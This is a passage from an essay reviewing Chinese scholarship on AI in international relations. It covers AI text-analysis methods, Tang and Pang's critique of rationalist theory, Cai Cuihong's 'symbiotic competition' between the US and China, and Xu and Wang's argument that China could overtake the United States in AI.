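### AI as a research tool

The January 2025 issue of *World Economics and Politics* included *国际关系文本的人工智能分析方法*, a four-page piece on AI methods for analysing international relations texts. A language model can sort thousands of speeches or articles by subject and attitude, which would take human readers months. It could, for example, help trace when Chinese scholars began to describe American technology policy as a threat. But someone would still have to decide which texts express an author's own judgement and which repeat official language, as von Sydow did case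 by case.

Tang Shiqi and Pang Xun of Peking University raised a more basic concern about such methods in *人工智能与国际关系学* ("AI and the study of international relations"), published in the 2025 AI issue. They argue that the discipline has long treated states as calculating machines. The American theorist Hans Morgenthau began with human desire but reduced it to a rational pursuit of power, and Kenneth Waltz then explained state behaviour by the structure of the international system, which left people out altogether. Software that searches for patterns in large datasets could strengthen this habit.

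Tang and Pang want scholars to pay more attention to moral judgement, which they believe AI can imitate but not experience. Their example is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, whose peaceful outcome they credit partly to individuals at sea and in the air who followed their own judgement at critical moments. This is a good argument against explaining the crisis only by the balance of power. It is a weaker argument against analysing texts by computer, because a program could help a historian find, in letters, orders and diaries, the people whom the standard account leaves out.

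### Interdependence and the AI race

Cai Cuihong published an article on big data in *World Economics and Politics* in 2014, but a major article on AI, *Beyond the Thucydides Trap?* (Cai, 2025), in *World Politics Studies*. In the later article, Cai challenges the idea that a rising power and a fearful established one tend towards war. Cai proposes "symbiotic competition", in which AI intensifies rivalry between the US and China but also gives them reasons to avoid a complete break.

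AI intensifies rivalry by strengthening armies, economies and governments. The competition extends to technical standards and to the values that algorithms promote. Cai cites an estimate from October 2025 that the United States had about 74 per cent of the world's high-end AI computing power and China 14 per cent. American private investment in AI was $109.1 billion in 2024, almost 12 times China's. But the gap between the two countries' best models on major tests shrank from double digits in 2023 to almost nothing in 2024, and Cai thinks this narrowing made the competition more intense.

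Cai finds the restraints in shared supply chains, shared dangers and international research communities. No country can make everything itself. American companies lead in chip design and design software, a Dutch company makes the most advanced lithography machines, factories in Taiwan and South Korea produce the chips, and mainland China is the largest market. Cai's vocabulary is linked to *World Economics and Politics* through a citation of Su Changhe's 2016 article there on symbiosis in Chinese diplomacy.

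The supply chain is stronger evidence that the United States and China will not separate completely than that they will not coerce each other. In Cai's own account of the chip controls, Washington uses China's dependence to slow the Chinese AI industry. Dependence may still make war less likely by making it more damaging. But Cai also advises China to improve its independent technological capabilities while deepening international cooperation. If China replaces American chips, it will be less exposed to sanctions, and one of the restraints in Cai's theory will weaken.

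Cai took a darker view of American policy in another article that year, *美国对华科技竞争"战争化"策略* ("America's 'war-like' strategy in technology competition with China"), written with Wang Biye. Cai and Wang compare US measures to the military strategies of attrition, denial, punishment and risk, and attribute the policy to panic in Washington about losing hegemony as the technological gap narrows. Cai's two articles are compatible if interdependence limits how far a hostile policy can go, but they differ considerably in emphasis, so neither alone represents Cai's position accurately.

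By 2026 American policy had changed again. Cai and Wang Yibo (2026), in *从技术到权力* ("From technology to power"), list an AI export programme among the policies that revealed the direction of Trump's second term. The Fudan commentary describes a move from denying China critical technology towards competing for control of the global AI ecosystem. That goal gives Washington a reason to sell AI abroad so that other countries come to rely on American systems, which makes Shen and Gong's work on technological dependence more relevant than it was in 2022.

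Competing journals also cover AI and US–China technology rivalry. Song, Zhao and Cai have all worked at Fudan's Center for American Studies and publish in several journals. In July 2026, a bimonthly from the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies (SIIS) ran a separate section on technology strategy and international order.

Xu Qiyuan, an economist and deputy director of IWEP, made a much more confident case about AI outside the journal. In a 2025 commentary for Project Syndicate, also published in the Taipei Times, he and Wang Yaqiang of the National University of Singapore suggested that Trump's policies might help China overtake the United States. Chinese internet companies had first copied American services, then adapted them to local users, and finally produced innovations such as TikTok. Xu and Wang expected AI to follow the same course, and placed DeepSeek's R1 model, released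 in January 2025, in the second stage.

They reported that R1 was 30 to 50 times cheaper to use than OpenAI's model, and that the performance gap between the best Chinese and American models had fallen from 9.3 per cent in 2024 to 1.7 per cent by February 2025. China also had more engineers, a vast manufacturing sector and more than twice America's electricity output. Meanwhile, the Trump administration was cutting research funds and discouraging foreign talent, and companies such as OpenAI were becoming more closed while Chinese ones embraced open-source models.

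Xu and Wang's comparison with the internet is their weakest point, because WeChat and TikTok did not depend on processors that a rival government could withhold. They mention the chip restrictions only briefly, as something that compounds China's internal problems. Electricity is useful to a data centre only if its owner can also get chips. Xu and Wang see China's prospects as depending mainly on its engineers, its market and American mistakes, while Song and Zhang had focused on what the United States was still willing to sell.
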